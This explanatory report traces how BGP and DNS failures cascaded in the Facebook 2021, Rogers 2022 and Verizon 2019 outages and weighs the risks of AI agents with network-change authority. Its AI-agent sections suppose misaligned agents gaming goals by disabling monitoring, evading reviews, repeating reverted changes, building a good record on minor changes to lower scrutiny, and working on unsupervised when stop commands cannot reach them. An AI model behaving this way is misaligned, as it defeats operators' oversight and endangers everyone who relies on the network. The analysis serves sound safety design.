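# AI agents and cascading failures of core internet infrastructure

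## How internet traffic depends on routing, naming and automated configuration

The internet consists of nearly 80,000 separately run networks that pass traffic to one another. Message delivery depends on two systems that all of them share. The Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) carries information about which network can reach which addresses, and the Domain Name System (DNS) turns names such as example.com into the numeric IP addresses that machines use. Large operators configure both through software that can apply a change to thousands of machines within minutes.

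Since 2019, several very large outages have each begun with one faulty change to these systems, made by a person or program that had permission to make it. Operators are now connecting AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions, to some of the same tools. Studying how the earlier outages spread can therefore help us understand what such an agent could break, either by mistake or while pursuing a goal its operator did not intend.

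### Autonomous systems, prefixes and routes

An autonomous system (AS) is a network, or group of networks, with one routing policy and an identifying number. Internet providers have them, and so do many universities, banks and web companies. According to *A Border Gateway Protocol 4 (BGP-4)*, the standard that defines the protocol (Rekhter, Li and Hares, 2006), an AS appears to other networks as a single unit with one consistent picture of the destinations reachable through it, however many routers it contains. An automated report on RIPE's *routing-wg*, a mailing list for network operators, counted 79,532 autonomous systems on 17 October 2026. About 68,000 of them announced only their own addresses, while the other 11,176 also carried traffic for other networks, which operators call transit.

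Autonomous systems announce their addresses in blocks, or prefixes. An IPv4 address, the older kind, is a 32-bit number written as four numbers between 0 and 255. *CIDR Address Strategy* (Fuller and Li, 2006) explains that the number after the slash in a prefix is the number of leading bits that all its addresses share. The prefix 203.0.113.0/24 fixes 24 bits and leaves 8 free, so it holds 2^8, or 256, addresses. A /25 holds 128 and a /16 holds 65,536. The October 2026 report found 1,083,516 IPv4 prefixes in the global routing table.

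A BGP announcement offers a route to a prefix, and a withdrawal takes it back. APNIC's *BGP in 2025* (2026), an annual review from the address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, describes how a router handles each. When a router receives an announcement, it compares the new route with those it already holds for that prefix. If the new route is better, the router starts using it and announces it to its neighbours, which repeat the procedure. One network's announcement can therefore reach the whole internet without any central body approving it. When a router receives a withdrawal of the route it was using, it switches to the best of the other routes its neighbours have offered and announces the replacement. If no other route remains, it passes the withdrawal on. Once the last route to a prefix has gone, packets for those addresses cannot be delivered.

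When two announced address blocks overlap, routers send traffic for the shared addresses toward the network that announced the smaller block. Suppose network A announces 203.0.113.0/24 and network B announces 203.0.113.0/25, using addresses that *IPv4 Address Blocks Reserved for Documentation* (Arkko, Cotton and Vegoda, 2010) sets aside for examples. B's block is the lower half of A's, the 128 addresses that end in 0 to 127.

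| Destination | Matching routes | Where the packet goes |
|---|---|---|
| 203.0.113.10 | A's /24 and B's /25 | B |
| 203.0.113.200 | A's /24 only | A |
| 203.0.113.10, after B withdraws its route | A's /24 only | A |

Routers apply this longest-match rule before they compare path quality, so B receives the traffic for 203.0.113.10 even if A is much closer, and even if B's announcement was a typing error. The example is smaller in scale than most real cases. The October 2026 table contained nearly 690,000 /24 prefixes but only 702 /25s and none longer than that, so in practice the rule matters mostly for blocks of 256 or more addresses.

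The longest-match rule has good uses. For example, when a company changes provider but keeps its addresses, they still sit inside the old provider's larger block, and traffic reaches the company because the new provider announces the smaller block. More specific prefixes made up 544,000 of the roughly 1,050,000 in the routing table that APNIC recorded in January 2026. The rule does not distinguish deliberate announcements of these prefixes from accidental ones. Operators can check some announcements against the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), a system of signed statements about who may use which addresses, but the basic protocol includes no such check.

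BGP modestly limits how fast updates spread. Rekhter and colleagues suggest that a router wait 30 seconds between successive updates about the same destination to the same outside neighbour. This delay spaces out messages but does not check their content, and APNIC warns that BGP would do nothing to damp a flood of unstable announcements and might well amplify it. A router that receives more updates than it can process falls behind and passes on outdated information. If it begins to drop updates, BGP does not resend them on a schedule. The router may then keep advertising routes that no longer exist, or packets may circle in a loop until they expire. A loop can fill the links it runs over, which causes further outages and therefore further updates. APNIC describes this as a worst case and does not report that it happened in 2025.

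### Customers, providers and peers

How far a route should travel depends on business as well as engineering. Herdes, Xygkou and Zhang describe the two usual relationships between neighbouring networks in *BGP Role model*, written for Cloudflare, a company that relays and protects traffic for many websites. Either a customer pays a provider for access to the rest of the internet, or two peers exchange traffic, typically without payment.

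The rules for passing on routes follow from who pays. An AS may give its customers every route it has, because they pay to reach the whole internet. It should give its providers and peers only its own routes and those of its customers. For example, a company that buys access from two providers for reliability correctly announces its own prefixes to both. If it also passes the first provider's routes to the second, it causes a route leak, which means that a route has been passed to a neighbour that should not have received it. The second provider may then start sending traffic for the first through the company's own lines. The company earns nothing from this traffic and may not have the capacity for it, in which case packets arrive late or not at all.

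Basic BGP has no field for stating the relationship between two networks, so each operator has had to express the rules by hand, as filters on every connection. Herdes and colleagues call these "complex, error-prone routing policies". If one filter is missing, a neighbour can receive routes it should not have, and the neighbour's own filters then determine whether those routes spread further. The safety of the shared system therefore depends on configurations that the operators of some 80,000 networks maintain separately.

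### Names, caches and the need for a route

People and programs mostly use domain names, so a device has to look up the matching address before it can connect. *DNS Terminology* (Hoffman and Fujiwara, 2024) distinguishes authoritative servers from recursive resolvers. An authoritative server holds the records for a domain and can answer queries about it without contacting other servers. A recursive resolver, run by an internet provider or a company such as Google or Cloudflare, receives the query from the user's device and either answers it from a stored copy or queries other servers until it has the answer.

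Resolvers answer most queries from stored copies, or caches, instead of asking the authoritative servers. Each record comes with a time to live (TTL), the longest a resolver may keep it before asking again. With a TTL of one hour, a resolver that fetched an address at noon can answer from its cache until one o'clock, even if the authoritative server fails at five past twelve. But if an operator publishes a wrong record and corrects it ten minutes later, resolvers that fetched the wrong one may keep giving it out for the rest of the hour. Resolvers also store failures for a time, which Hoffman and Fujiwara call negative caching.

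DNS in turn depends on BGP, because a resolver's query has to be routed to the authoritative server like any other packet. Facebook's outage in October 2021 is the standard example. *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet*, by Martinho and Strickx, describes the outage as seen from Cloudflare, which runs a large public resolver. Cloudflare's engineers first noticed an error on lookups of facebook.com and suspected their own resolver. Then they saw that Facebook had stopped announcing the routes to the prefixes that held its DNS servers. Santosh Janardhan of Facebook wrote, in a statement quoted in Communications of the ACM, that "our DNS servers became unreachable even though they were still operational."

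Routing data collected that day show that one of the missing DNS prefixes lay inside a much larger Facebook block, a /17, whose route was still in the table. By the longest-match rule, packets for the DNS servers should have fallen back to that route. But a route brings packets only as far as the network that announced it. A configuration change had disabled Facebook's internal backbone, and lookups failed worldwide.

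Apps and users then retried, many of them repeatedly, and resolvers worldwide received about 30 times the usual number of queries. Cloudflare's resolver had spare capacity and kept answering most requests within 10 milliseconds. Martinho and Strickx note that the surge could have caused delays and timeouts on other platforms.

### The control plane and the software that changes it

Network engineers distinguish the control plane, the systems that decide where traffic goes, from the data plane, the equipment that carries it. BGP chooses routes in the control plane, and routers forward packets in the data plane. *Control planes and data planes*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, extends the distinction to other services. For example, starting a new virtual server is a control-plane action, while the running server is part of the data plane. AWS deliberately keeps its data planes simpler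 than its control planes and expects them to fail less often.

A well-designed data plane can keep running without the more complex control plane. AWS's *Static stability* describes a design in which the data plane keeps its existing state and continues working when the control plane fails. This protects against a control plane that stops sending instructions, but much less against a working one that sends a wrong instruction, because the equipment follows it as designed and replaces a good state with a bad one. A mistaken BGP withdrawal and a valid command to install a faulty configuration are both instructions of this kind.

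Such instructions now come largely from change automation, software that writes or applies configuration without a person entering each command. *How our configuration management actually works*, by the security company Imperva, describes the usual sequence on its own network. The configuration is stored in a repository, a shared archive that records every version of every file. An engineer edits a separate copy, called a branch. Each time the engineer uploads the branch, automated tests load the resulting configuration onto a lab device, check the syntax and try some functions. If a change affects many devices, the system tests the configuration of only one, chosen at random. A colleague then reviews the change by eye before the engineer merges it into the main version, ready for deployment.

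Operators can also manage DNS records this way. In 2016 Cloudflare described moving some of its records from handwritten scripts into a repository managed with Salt, a tool that applies configuration to machines. It wanted one authoritative copy and a colleague's review of each change. The scale has since grown, and *Finding the grain of sand in a heap of Salt* (Onikute, Bezema and Rhodes) reports peaks at Cloudflare of hundreds of changes in 15 minutes on thousands of servers. At that rate, working out which change caused a failure becomes a separate engineering problem.

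This arrangement has clear advantages over typing commands into routers one at a time. Colleagues see a change before it takes effect, tests catch many mistakes, and the repository keeps the previous version. But the errors that remain affect more machines. A mistyped command on one router affects that router and whatever depends on it. A mistake in a shared template that passes the tests and review will reach every machine that uses the template, unless the operator first applies the change to a small share of them and watches the results, a practice called staged rollout.

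### AI agents in the same position

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions with tools. In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of such systems in network and IT operations, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) add that an agent keeps track of its progress from step to step and may need a person's approval at some of them. In their example, a service slows down after a routine software update. The agent looks up recent changes, runs a few queries on logs and measurements, and proposes a remedy, such as undoing the update. Any action that alters the live system then goes through checks and a limited trial.

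The survey ranks agents by their authority. Agents at the lowest level only read and summarise. Those above them recommend steps for a person to take, and those higher still draft configuration changes and run safety checks on them. Agents at the top level submit changes continuously and verify the results themselves. An agent at the lowest level can mislead an engineer but cannot withdraw a route. One with permission to merge and deploy replaces the engineer or the script in the sequence above, and the machines downstream will apply its changes just as they applied theirs. Bilal and colleagues find comparatively strong evidence for agents in reading and diagnosis, but much less complete evidence where agents come close to changing configuration, which is also where an error would do the most damage.

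Such an agent can cause damage in two ways. An erroneous agent makes a mistake while pursuing the goal it was given. For example, when asked to retire an unused prefix, it might withdraw one that customers still depend on. A misaligned agent pursues a goal its operator did not intend. If asked to reduce the number of alarms, it might aim only to silence them and switch off the monitoring without fixing the faults.

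A route withdrawal has the same effect on a router whether the agent that made it was mistaken or misaligned. A mistaken agent has no reason to avoid checks or resist correction, so tests, reviews and automatic reversal should work on its changes roughly as they do on an engineer's. A misaligned agent may have such a reason, and it might also repeat a change that somebody has undone. Past accidents are therefore a better guide to mistaken agents than to misaligned ones. Most of the safeguards in those cases were meant to catch honest mistakes, so their performance is weak evidence of how well they would stop an agent that wanted its change to get through.

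### How far a failure spreads

A cascading failure is one in which the loss of one part causes others to fail in turn. At Facebook, the loss of the backbone led to the loss of the DNS routes, which made every name under facebook.com unusable. The surge of repeated queries could have caused further failures, but Cloudflare's resolver had enough spare capacity to handle it. The blast radius of a change is the share of a system that the change can damage. Designers try to limit it by dividing systems into modules that keep failures inside, which AWS's *fault tolerance and fault isolation* compares to containers. Hidden dependencies let failures spread between modules that are separate only in the design.

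Outages of core infrastructure fall into three scales, according to how many separately run systems fail:

- One service: a single website or cloud product stops, while its operator's other systems keep working.
- One large provider or country: most of what one company runs fails together, along with everyone who depends on it. Facebook in 2021 belongs here, and so does the failure in 2022 of Rogers, one of Canada's main telecommunications companies.
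- Many independent networks: the fault passes through BGP into autonomous systems whose operators neither made the change nor approved it.

A failure at a smaller scale can do more harm than one at a larger scale. A day-long outage at a national provider, for example, can hurt more people than a brief route leak through dozens of networks. At the third scale, no single operator controls all the equipment involved, so stopping the damage can depend on several of them.

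Incidents that did not involve AI show how far one authorised change has spread through real systems, and an agent with the same permissions could spread the same change just as far. They do not show how often an agent would make such a change. The expected damage from agents depends on how many changes they make, what share of these are faulty, what share of the faulty ones pass the checks, and how far each of those spreads. Past incidents are evidence mainly about the last factor and, to some extent, the third. Even this evidence is skewed towards bad outcomes, because companies publish accounts of the errors that got through and seldom of the ones that a test or a colleague caught.

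## Facebook 2021 and Rogers 2022: errors that also locked out the engineers

On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp became unreachable worldwide for six to seven hours. On 8 July 2022, the Canadian company Rogers lost its mobile, home internet and business networks across the country for about 26 hours. Both outages began during routine maintenance. They lasted so long largely because the engineers' tools, and at Rogers also their telephones, depended on the network that had failed.

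### How one command disconnected Facebook

Facebook's large data centres store its data and do most of its computing, while smaller facilities connect them to the rest of the internet. A private backbone of tens of thousands of miles of fibre-optic cable links them all. When someone opens the app, the request goes to the nearest smaller facility and then over the backbone to a large data centre, which sends back the content. The smaller facilities also answer DNS queries for Facebook's domains. Facebook described this arrangement and the sequence of failures in an account it posted the day after the outage.

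Engineers often take part of the backbone out of service to repair a fibre, add capacity or update a router. During one such job, a command intended to assess available capacity took down all the connections in Facebook's backbone. Facebook's systems audit such commands and should have blocked it, but a bug in the audit tool let it run. Richard (2022), in *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*, a talk for Meta, as Facebook is now called, attributed the failure to configuration changes that resulted from such commands. Draining a router means moving its traffic elsewhere before working on it, but with every backbone router drained at once, none was left to carry the traffic.

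Facebook has published neither the command nor the bug in its audit tool. When a reporter for Communications of the ACM's *What Caused the Facebook Outage?* asked about the tool, a spokesman had nothing to add to the company's post. The post also doesn't specify whether a person typed the command or the system that manages backbone capacity generated it. The audit tool was supposed to stop the command in either case, and the same bug would have let it through if an AI agent with permission had run it.

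Johnny Young, a security specialist formerly of IBM, told the magazine he found it alarming that the audit tool could be a single point of failure. Fred Cohen, who runs a security consultancy, told it that "no single act should have this level of consequence" and called Facebook negligent. Both were relying on the short public account, which does not list Facebook's other safeguards but does show that none of them stopped the command once the audit had failed.

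The loss of the backbone then caused a second failure. Facebook's DNS servers run a health check and stop announcing their own addresses through BGP if they cannot reach the data centres. This works well when a single facility loses its connection, because it can no longer serve users properly and withdrawing its routes lets queries go to a facility that can. On 4 October every facility lost the data centres at the same moment, so they all stopped announcing their addresses and none remained to take over.

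Medina (2021) reconstructed the effect from outside in *Facebook Outage Analysis*, using data from the monitoring company ThousandEyes. At about 15:39 UTC Facebook withdrew the routes to hundreds of its prefixes. It restored most of them almost immediately, but the specific routes to its DNS servers stayed down. In the routing table of Cogent, a large transit provider, Facebook had 309 prefixes at noon and 259 at 16:00, and nearly all the missing ones held DNS servers. Queries to two of Facebook's four nameservers therefore stopped at the first internet provider they reached. The remaining /17 route covered only the other two, so queries to those got as far as the edge of Facebook's network and stopped there.

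Facebook said its backbone failed before DNS did. Medina's measurements fit this, since they show connection errors just before DNS failed and for some time after it returned. The apps would have stopped working even if every DNS server had kept answering, because the data centres behind them were cut off. Many users and journalists took the outage for a DNS failure because failed lookups were the first symptom they could see. The withdrawn DNS routes caused the surge of repeated queries at other companies' resolvers and disabled tools that Facebook's engineers needed for the repair.

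Facebook could not have fixed the outage by moving its DNS to an outside company partway through. Resolvers could cache the records listing Facebook's nameservers for two days, so many would have kept querying the unreachable ones. According to Medina, Amazon kept the records for amazon.com with two outside DNS companies. Such an arrangement helps only if it is in place before the failure starts.

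### Why the repair had to happen on site

Facebook's engineers could not use their usual remote connections to reach the routers and reverse the change, because those connections ran over the failed network. The loss of DNS had also broken many of the internal tools they used to investigate outages. Facebook reported that its out-of-band access, which is meant to let engineers reach equipment when the main network fails, was down too, but did not explain why.

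The company therefore sent engineers to the data centres. San Jose Inside's *Gone in Minutes, Out for Hours* reports that Workplace, the internal communications platform, was down, and that staff had trouble making calls on company phones and receiving email from outside. Some could not enter buildings or conference rooms because their digital badges had stopped working, and security engineers could not get to server areas to assess the damage. A small team went to the data centre in Santa Clara to attempt a manual reset.

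Physical security delayed the engineers further. Facebook designs its data centres to be hard to enter, and its routers and other hardware to be hard to modify even for someone standing next to them. Staff had to activate special access procedures before they could work on the machines. Facebook later argued that better everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare event.

After restoring the backbone, Facebook brought services back step by step. Individual data centres had reported drops in power use of tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of all traffic could have strained their electrical systems. It could also have overwhelmed the caches, which store frequently used data so that the databases do not have to answer every request. Staff had practised controlling a rising load in "storm" drills, in which the company deliberately takes a service, a data centre or a whole region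 offline. No drill had simulated the loss of the entire backbone, but the experience still applied, and services returned without another general failure.

Martinho and Strickx saw Facebook's BGP activity resume at about 21:00 UTC and lookups of facebook.com succeed again at 21:20. Medina found that most users were back by 22:45. Published durations range from just under six hours to more than seven, partly because sources use different markers of recovery. A Reuters report carried by TechCentral put the number of affected users at 3.5 billion and said the outage was the largest ever tracked by Downdetector, which collects fault reports.

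### Rogers and the deleted filter

Rogers carried its mobile and fixed-line traffic over one shared core network. The fullest public account of its 2022 outage is Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review for the CRTC, Canada's telecommunications regulator. The published version omits many figures and equipment details through redaction, but it explains the central mechanism of the failure.

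The Rogers outage involved two layers of routers. Distribution routers collect traffic from the networks that serve customers and pass it to the core routers, which carry it across the country and out to the internet. Rogers used BGP to exchange routes with other companies and a second protocol, Open Shortest Path First (OSPF), to tell its own routers how to reach one another. OSPF is suited to the limited number of routes inside one company. Each router keeps a detailed map of the network in memory, so a route added in one place takes up space in many others. The full BGP table covers the whole internet and contains far more routes.

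The distribution routers had a rule that copied routes from BGP into OSPF, and a filter that limited which routes it copied. Xona Partners link the filter to some old DNS addresses. Rogers was changing how its routers learned the addresses of its wireless DNS servers, and its staff deleted the filter during a configuration cleanup. Without the filter, the copying rule applied to the full BGP table.

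Rogers committed the change to the first router at 4:43 a.m. Eastern time. Core gateways began to fail within two minutes. By 4:58 the flood of routes had exceeded the memory of all the core routers, which could no longer process traffic. Mobile service, home internet, telephone and business connections stopped across Canada. Rogers had redundant equipment and had divided its network into regions, but the extra core routers received the same flood.

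A simple limit could have contained the error. Operators can set a maximum number of routes that a core router will accept, or that a distribution router may copy from BGP into OSPF. Xona Partners describe both limits as established practice, because telecoms companies have made similar mistakes before, and found that Rogers had implemented neither. Such a limit blocks an implausible number of routes whatever the cause, so it would work equally well on a mistake by an engineer, a script or an AI agent.

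Human review failed because Rogers' risk-scoring algorithm counted earlier successes in a change's favour. The deletion belonged to the sixth of seven phases in an upgrade that had begun weeks earlier. Rogers first rated the work as high risk, but it rated later phases as medium and the deletion as low. The deletion therefore needed no laboratory test, additional scrutiny or approval from senior staff. The success of the earlier phases was poor evidence about the effect of deleting a routing filter, which Xona Partners would have rated as high risk regardless of those successes.

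This weakness matters for agents because they can quickly build up a long record of successful changes. Under a scoring rule like the one at Rogers, an agent that had correctly updated a thousand descriptions of router ports might face less scrutiny when it first edited a filter. The record would be even less informative about a misaligned agent, which might behave well on minor changes but not on one that affects its own goal.

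### Fourteen hours to find the cause

Rogers had a management network for reaching its equipment, but that network depended on the failed core. Rogers's network operations centre, where staff monitor and control the system, had no backup connection from another company. Technicians had to travel to the routers. Staff reached the operations centre just over two hours after the faulty change.

They also had trouble reaching one another, since most relied on Rogers for mobile and internet service. A few had SIM cards from competing companies. Rogers obtained more and had them delivered to its sites by hand, but it sent the first ones only about five hours into the outage. At 6:00 the chief technology officer had warned his counterparts at the competitors Bell and Telus about possible cyberattacks, which suggests that Rogers had not yet ruled one out.

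The engineers initially had no access to the error logs of the crashed routers. They knew which changes the company had made that night, but there were several, and the incident team identified two as possible causes. The team first focused on the core routers, where the symptoms were, but the fault was in the configuration of the distribution routers. Equipment vendors might have helped with the diagnosis but were not actively involved early on. Rogers took about 14 hours to identify the cause.

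Automatic rollback returns a router to its previous configuration if the engineer loses contact before confirming a change. Rogers had not enabled it on either type of router, but Xona Partners were unsure that it would have helped on the distribution routers. One possible problem is that those routers were not the ones that crashed, so an engineer could have seen a change succeed there and confirmed it before the damage elsewhere became visible.

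Once the engineers knew the cause, they restored the network in stages, starting with the central and eastern regions. They limited how fast mobile phones could register, because millions of phones trying to reconnect at once can overload the systems that admit them. Rogers had learned this from an outage in April 2021. Some customers had service again by 20:32, and customers in every region had it by 22:03, but restoration continued until 7:00 the next morning.

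| | Facebook, 2021 | Rogers, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the outage to the turning point | About 5 hours 20 minutes, until BGP routes began to return | About 14 hours, until engineers identified the cause |
| Turning point to general recovery | About 1 hour 45 minutes | About 12 hours |
| Total | About 7 hours | About 26 hours |

The turning points differ because Facebook has not published when it identified the cause, so its first period includes some repair work. Even so, reaching the equipment and finding the fault took more than half of each outage. Access problems seem to have been the main cause of Facebook's delay. Rogers had problems with both access and diagnosis, and a better connection to the routers would have helped with both by letting the engineers reach the equipment and read the logs.

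### Emergency calls, public alerts and payments

More than 12 million customers lost service at Rogers. IT World Canada reported the company's own count as 10.242 million wireless and 2.92 million wireline customers. That is far fewer than Facebook's 3.5 billion users, but Rogers customers lost more essential services. The regulator's head confirmed in *Statement by Ian Scott, Chairperson and CEO of the CRTC* (Scott, 2022) that the outage had prevented access to the 9-1-1 emergency number and to public alerts.

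Mobile phones can often place an emergency call through another company's network when their own is missing. At Rogers, the radio masts were still working and only the core behind them had failed, so phones stayed connected to Rogers and most did not switch automatically. Xona Partners found that some calls got through on the older 2G and 3G networks when the core was briefly up, and Rogers reported that some newer phones searched for another network by themselves. Customers could also have made their phones use another network by removing the SIM card, but Rogers did not tell them this.

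The number of failed emergency calls is not public. Rogers acknowledged in a reply quoted by Cartt.ca that it had completed some 9-1-1 calls but not all. Xona Partners concluded that a large proportion of customers could not reach 9-1-1, but the published review omits the success rates. Rogers had no statistics on unsuccessful calls from fixed lines. Call counts would also be hard to interpret, since people redial after a failure and some call 9-1-1 only to test their phones. The evidence shows a serious loss of access to help, but it is not enough to estimate deaths or injuries.

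Rogers was also slow to warn the organisations that could have responded. It took almost four hours to notify the companies that run the 9-1-1 networks. No Canadian rule required earlier notice, whereas a US rule adopted that November requires it within 30 minutes of discovery. Pelmorex, which distributes Canada's emergency alerts, learned of the outage from news reports and had to contact Rogers itself. Rogers's systems could still receive the alerts but not deliver them to customers' phones. The first successful alert went out on the afternoon of 9 July.

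Payments failed because financial institutions used Rogers for their own connections. Xona Partners lists Interac, which runs Canada's main debit and money-transfer network, among the customers that lost service, and the outage interrupted its e-Transfers and electronic payments. Even people with a Bell phone and a bank that did not use Rogers could therefore be unable to pay. In its *Commission Letter adressed to Ted Woodhead*, the CRTC asked Rogers why it could not have contained the outage before it reached Interac. Rogers told the regulator that it lacked the data to model the total economic loss. It also said that many critical-care services and major infrastructure customers have backup connections, which suggests that the damage depended partly on whether each customer had bought one in advance.

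The evidence on the effects of Facebook's outage concerns ordinary communication and trade. Communications of the ACM quotes a mattress company that lost a day of advertising during a sale, and a network analyst whose children's school in Spain had relied on WhatsApp for all its messages. It also cites an estimate that Facebook itself lost about $60 million.

### Redundant equipment with a shared weakness

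Both companies had plenty of spare equipment, and in both cases it failed together with the rest. Facebook had DNS servers at many sites, but all of them needed the backbone to pass the same health check. A site that failed the check withdrew its routes, which is the right response if only that site is cut off from the data centres. However, a site cannot detect whether the others are cut off too. In this outage they all were, and continuing to answer would at least have kept Facebook's names resolvable and reduced the flood of repeated queries.

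Rogers had no comparable health check. Its distribution routers followed a valid configuration, and its core routers accepted the routes they received. RPKI would not have stopped either failure, because neither company announced anyone else's addresses. Facebook withdrew its own routes, and Rogers sent too many routes to its own routers.

Rogers responded by planning a separate core for its wireless network, at a cost of $261 million, so that one fault would no longer take down mobile and fixed service together. Xona Partners supported the idea but said it would help only if Rogers did not apply the same faulty upgrade to both cores at the same time. Xona did not consider the shared core a design flaw, because many large operators have one. Rogers similarly argued to Canada's Competition Tribunal that its outage could have happened at any provider with a shared core. The cheaper measures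 were probably more urgent. Rogers set limits on routing data, built a separate management network and installed backup lines from other companies. In July 2024 the CRTC accepted, in its *Secretary General Letter addressed to Jason Ball* (2024), that the measures had addressed the cause.

### When the repair tools are AI agents

Repair tools are hard to keep independent of the network they repair, because new dependencies keep appearing. Meta (2022) described a test system called BellJar, which runs infrastructure software on machines cut off from all services except the few that the software's team expects to have in an emergency. BellJar then tests whether the team's written recovery steps work. The tests exposed unexpected dependencies. Authorisation checks had made some emergency tools dependent on Meta's web front end. Logging software could block the tools that start other programs,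 and a routine upgrade of a programming language had tied recovery tools to obscure services. Engineers also tended to forget that DNS is itself reached over a network.

A later incident tested these preparations. *(Almost) Fail & Tell* (Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta deployed a faulty version of a scheduler, the software that starts and stops programs across a group of machines. The scheduler stopped programs that should have kept running, including a data store that it depended on. It then failed, and engineers could not use it to install the corrected version. They recovered with a separate toolkit that can start programs without a scheduler. A staged rollout had confined the fault to one data centre, so Meta could send users elsewhere, and most noticed only a short interruption. Meta dates what appears to be the same incident to March 2025.

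Meta's *Lights Out, Systems On* (2026) reports a related problem from preparations for a sudden loss of power across a whole region. The shutdown signals sent to services also stopped the software coordinating the shutdown, which left other services without instructions. Meta solved this by letting the coordinating software ignore these signals.

An AI agent used for repairs would add dependencies. It has to reach the language model it runs on, which may be in the operator's data centre or at another company. It also needs logs and measurements to reason from, a path to the faulty equipment, and a service that authorises its actions. If Facebook had run such an agent over its backbone in 2021, the command that started the outage would have disabled the agent along with the other tools. An agent hosted outside Rogers might have kept running, but it could not have reached the routers or read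 their logs. Monitoring can have the same weakness. Airbnb's *Monitoring reliably at scale* describes a system that depended on the infrastructure it was supposed to monitor.

Engineers who were locked out of the network were able to drive to the building. An operator that relies on AI agents still needs people who can do this and know how to repair the network without the agents.

Agents could still shorten an outage if their data and connections survived. At Rogers, the key clue was in the records of that night's changes, which showed that a filter had been deleted two minutes before the first gateways failed. An agent with a copy of those records stored outside the network might have drawn attention to the distribution routers within minutes. It might also have made the engineers' mistake and concentrated on the routers that had crashed. It could then have made the outage worse by quickly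 making more changes to a network whose state nobody could observe.

Using several agents would not necessarily make the repair more reliable. If an operator placed one at every site, all running the same model with the same instructions, they could all respond to a lost connection by taking their sites out of service, much as Facebook's DNS servers did. Each might reasonably conclude that its own site was faulty. During the restart, an agent told to restore service as quickly as possible might turn everything on at once, unless its instructions or the surrounding system limited the load, as Facebook and Rogers did.

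The loss of access could also leave the operator unable to stop its own agents. If the stop command travels over the failed network, an agent that still has a local connection to some routers could keep working unsupervised. It might keep applying a mistaken repair, and a misaligned agent would face less oversight than usual when the network was least able to withstand further damage.

Agents could erode regular practice more easily than any other part of the remedy. Large outages are rare, so Meta's engineers rarely need their emergency tools, and Lopreiato and colleagues report that the company made recovery drills mandatory for this reason. Rogers held drills before July 2022, but they did not reveal the shortage of outside SIM cards or the missing backup line to the operations centre. If agents take over everyday repairs, engineers will have even less experience with the equipment, so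 some drills would have to begin with the agents switched off.

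## Verizon 2019 and Cloudflare 2026: routing errors that spread to other networks

Facebook and Rogers disconnected their own networks, which harmed the people and companies that relied on them. A route leak can also disrupt companies that have no dealings with the network that made the mistake. On 24 June 2019, routes from a small provider in Pennsylvania spread through Verizon, a major US carrier, and made many websites hard to reach for about two hours. On 22 January 2026, Cloudflare caused a shorter leak when one of its routers in Miami attracted traffic for other networks and discarded it.

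### How a leak draws traffic to the wrong network

*Problem Definition and Classification of BGP Route Leaks* (Sriram, Montgomery and colleagues, 2016) defines a leak as "the propagation of routing announcement(s) beyond their intended scope" and describes six types based on past incidents.

| Type | What the leaking network does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Passes one provider's routes to another provider |
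| 2 | Passes one peer's routes to another peer |
| 3 | Passes a provider's routes to a peer |
| 4 | Passes a peer's routes to a provider |
| 5 | Announces another network's prefix to a provider as if it were its own |
| 6 | Announces prefixes that should have stayed inside its own network, often small parts of a block it already announces |

If a company leaks routes from one of its internet providers, X, to another, Y, and Y accepts them, Y will normally choose them even over a direct route to X, because operators set their routers to prefer paths through paying customers. Y may also announce the routes to all its neighbours, as it does with any customer's routes, spreading the leak further.

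The detour through the company can overload its lines and lets the company inspect the packets. Some networks drop all the misdirected packets because they have no working path onward or block traffic not addressed to them or their customers.

A routing error can disrupt a network even when its owner has done nothing wrong. In one incident on the list, the provider Hathway leaked 336 Google prefixes to Airtel, interrupting Google's services across Europe and Asia. Google could not undo the error directly because the routers that had chosen the wrong path belonged to other companies.

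### June 2019: from a route optimiser to Verizon

DQE Communications, a regional provider in Pennsylvania, used a BGP optimiser, software that automatically adjusts routes to spread traffic over a network's outside connections. It does this partly by splitting other networks' prefixes into smaller ones. Cloudflare's *How Verizon and a BGP Optimizer Knocked Large Parts of the Internet Offline Today*, published on the day of the outage, gives an example. Cloudflare announced 104.20.0.0/20, a block of 4,096 addresses, and the optimiser split it into 104.20.0.0/21 and 104.20.8.0/21, with 2,048 addresses each. Under the longest-match rule, DQE's routers used the two halves instead of the original block and could send traffic for each over a different connection. Cloudflare had never announced these halves, which were useful only inside DQE.

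DQE also announced the routes to a customer, Allegheny Technologies, a metals manufacturer in Pittsburgh. Allegheny passed them to its second provider, Verizon, which accepted them and announced them to the rest of the internet. Catchpoint's *A Provider-to-Provider Route Leak Incident Review* (2020) classes Allegheny's step as a type 1 leak, from one provider to another, although the split prefixes also resemble the internal routes of type 6. In *Re: CloudFlare issues?*, a message sent to a mailing list for network operators on the day of the leak, Snijders (2019) suspected that Allegheny had just opened its connection to Verizon without setting rules for which routes to announce.

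The split prefixes made this leak much worse than an ordinary one. If Allegheny had leaked only the original /20, a distant network could have compared the leaked path with its existing one and kept whichever it preferred. But the distant network had no competing route for a /21, so any router that accepted the smaller prefix used it. Levy (2019), in *The deep-dive into how Verizon and a BGP Optimizer Knocked Large Parts*, found that the leak affected even Telecom Italia, which had a direct connection to Cloudflare.

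The leak spread in seconds. Levy lists times for 20 of the Cloudflare routes, and 16 of them appeared between 10:34:25 and 10:34:38 UTC. The last leaked route disappeared at 12:38:54, just over two hours after the first appeared. The Register's *BGP super-blunder* says the leak lasted nearly three hours, but the archived routing data support the shorter figure.

Published counts of the damage differ more widely:

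- The Register reported more than 20,000 prefixes, roughly 2% of the internet.
- Catchpoint later counted more than 65,000 prefixes, originating from over 4,000 networks, in the routes that Verizon itself announced.
- A quick count on the day by Andree Toonk, which Levy cites, found about 2,400 affected networks.
- Levy found at least 101 leaked Cloudflare routes in archives that had no direct feed from Verizon.

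The highest figures are for the leaked routes Verizon passed on, and most other networks picked up far fewer. Only 10% of the networks that gave Catchpoint's source a full routing table announced leaked routes to more than 800 prefixes. One likely reason is that many of the leaked routes were for prefixes at their original size, and other networks already had better paths to those.

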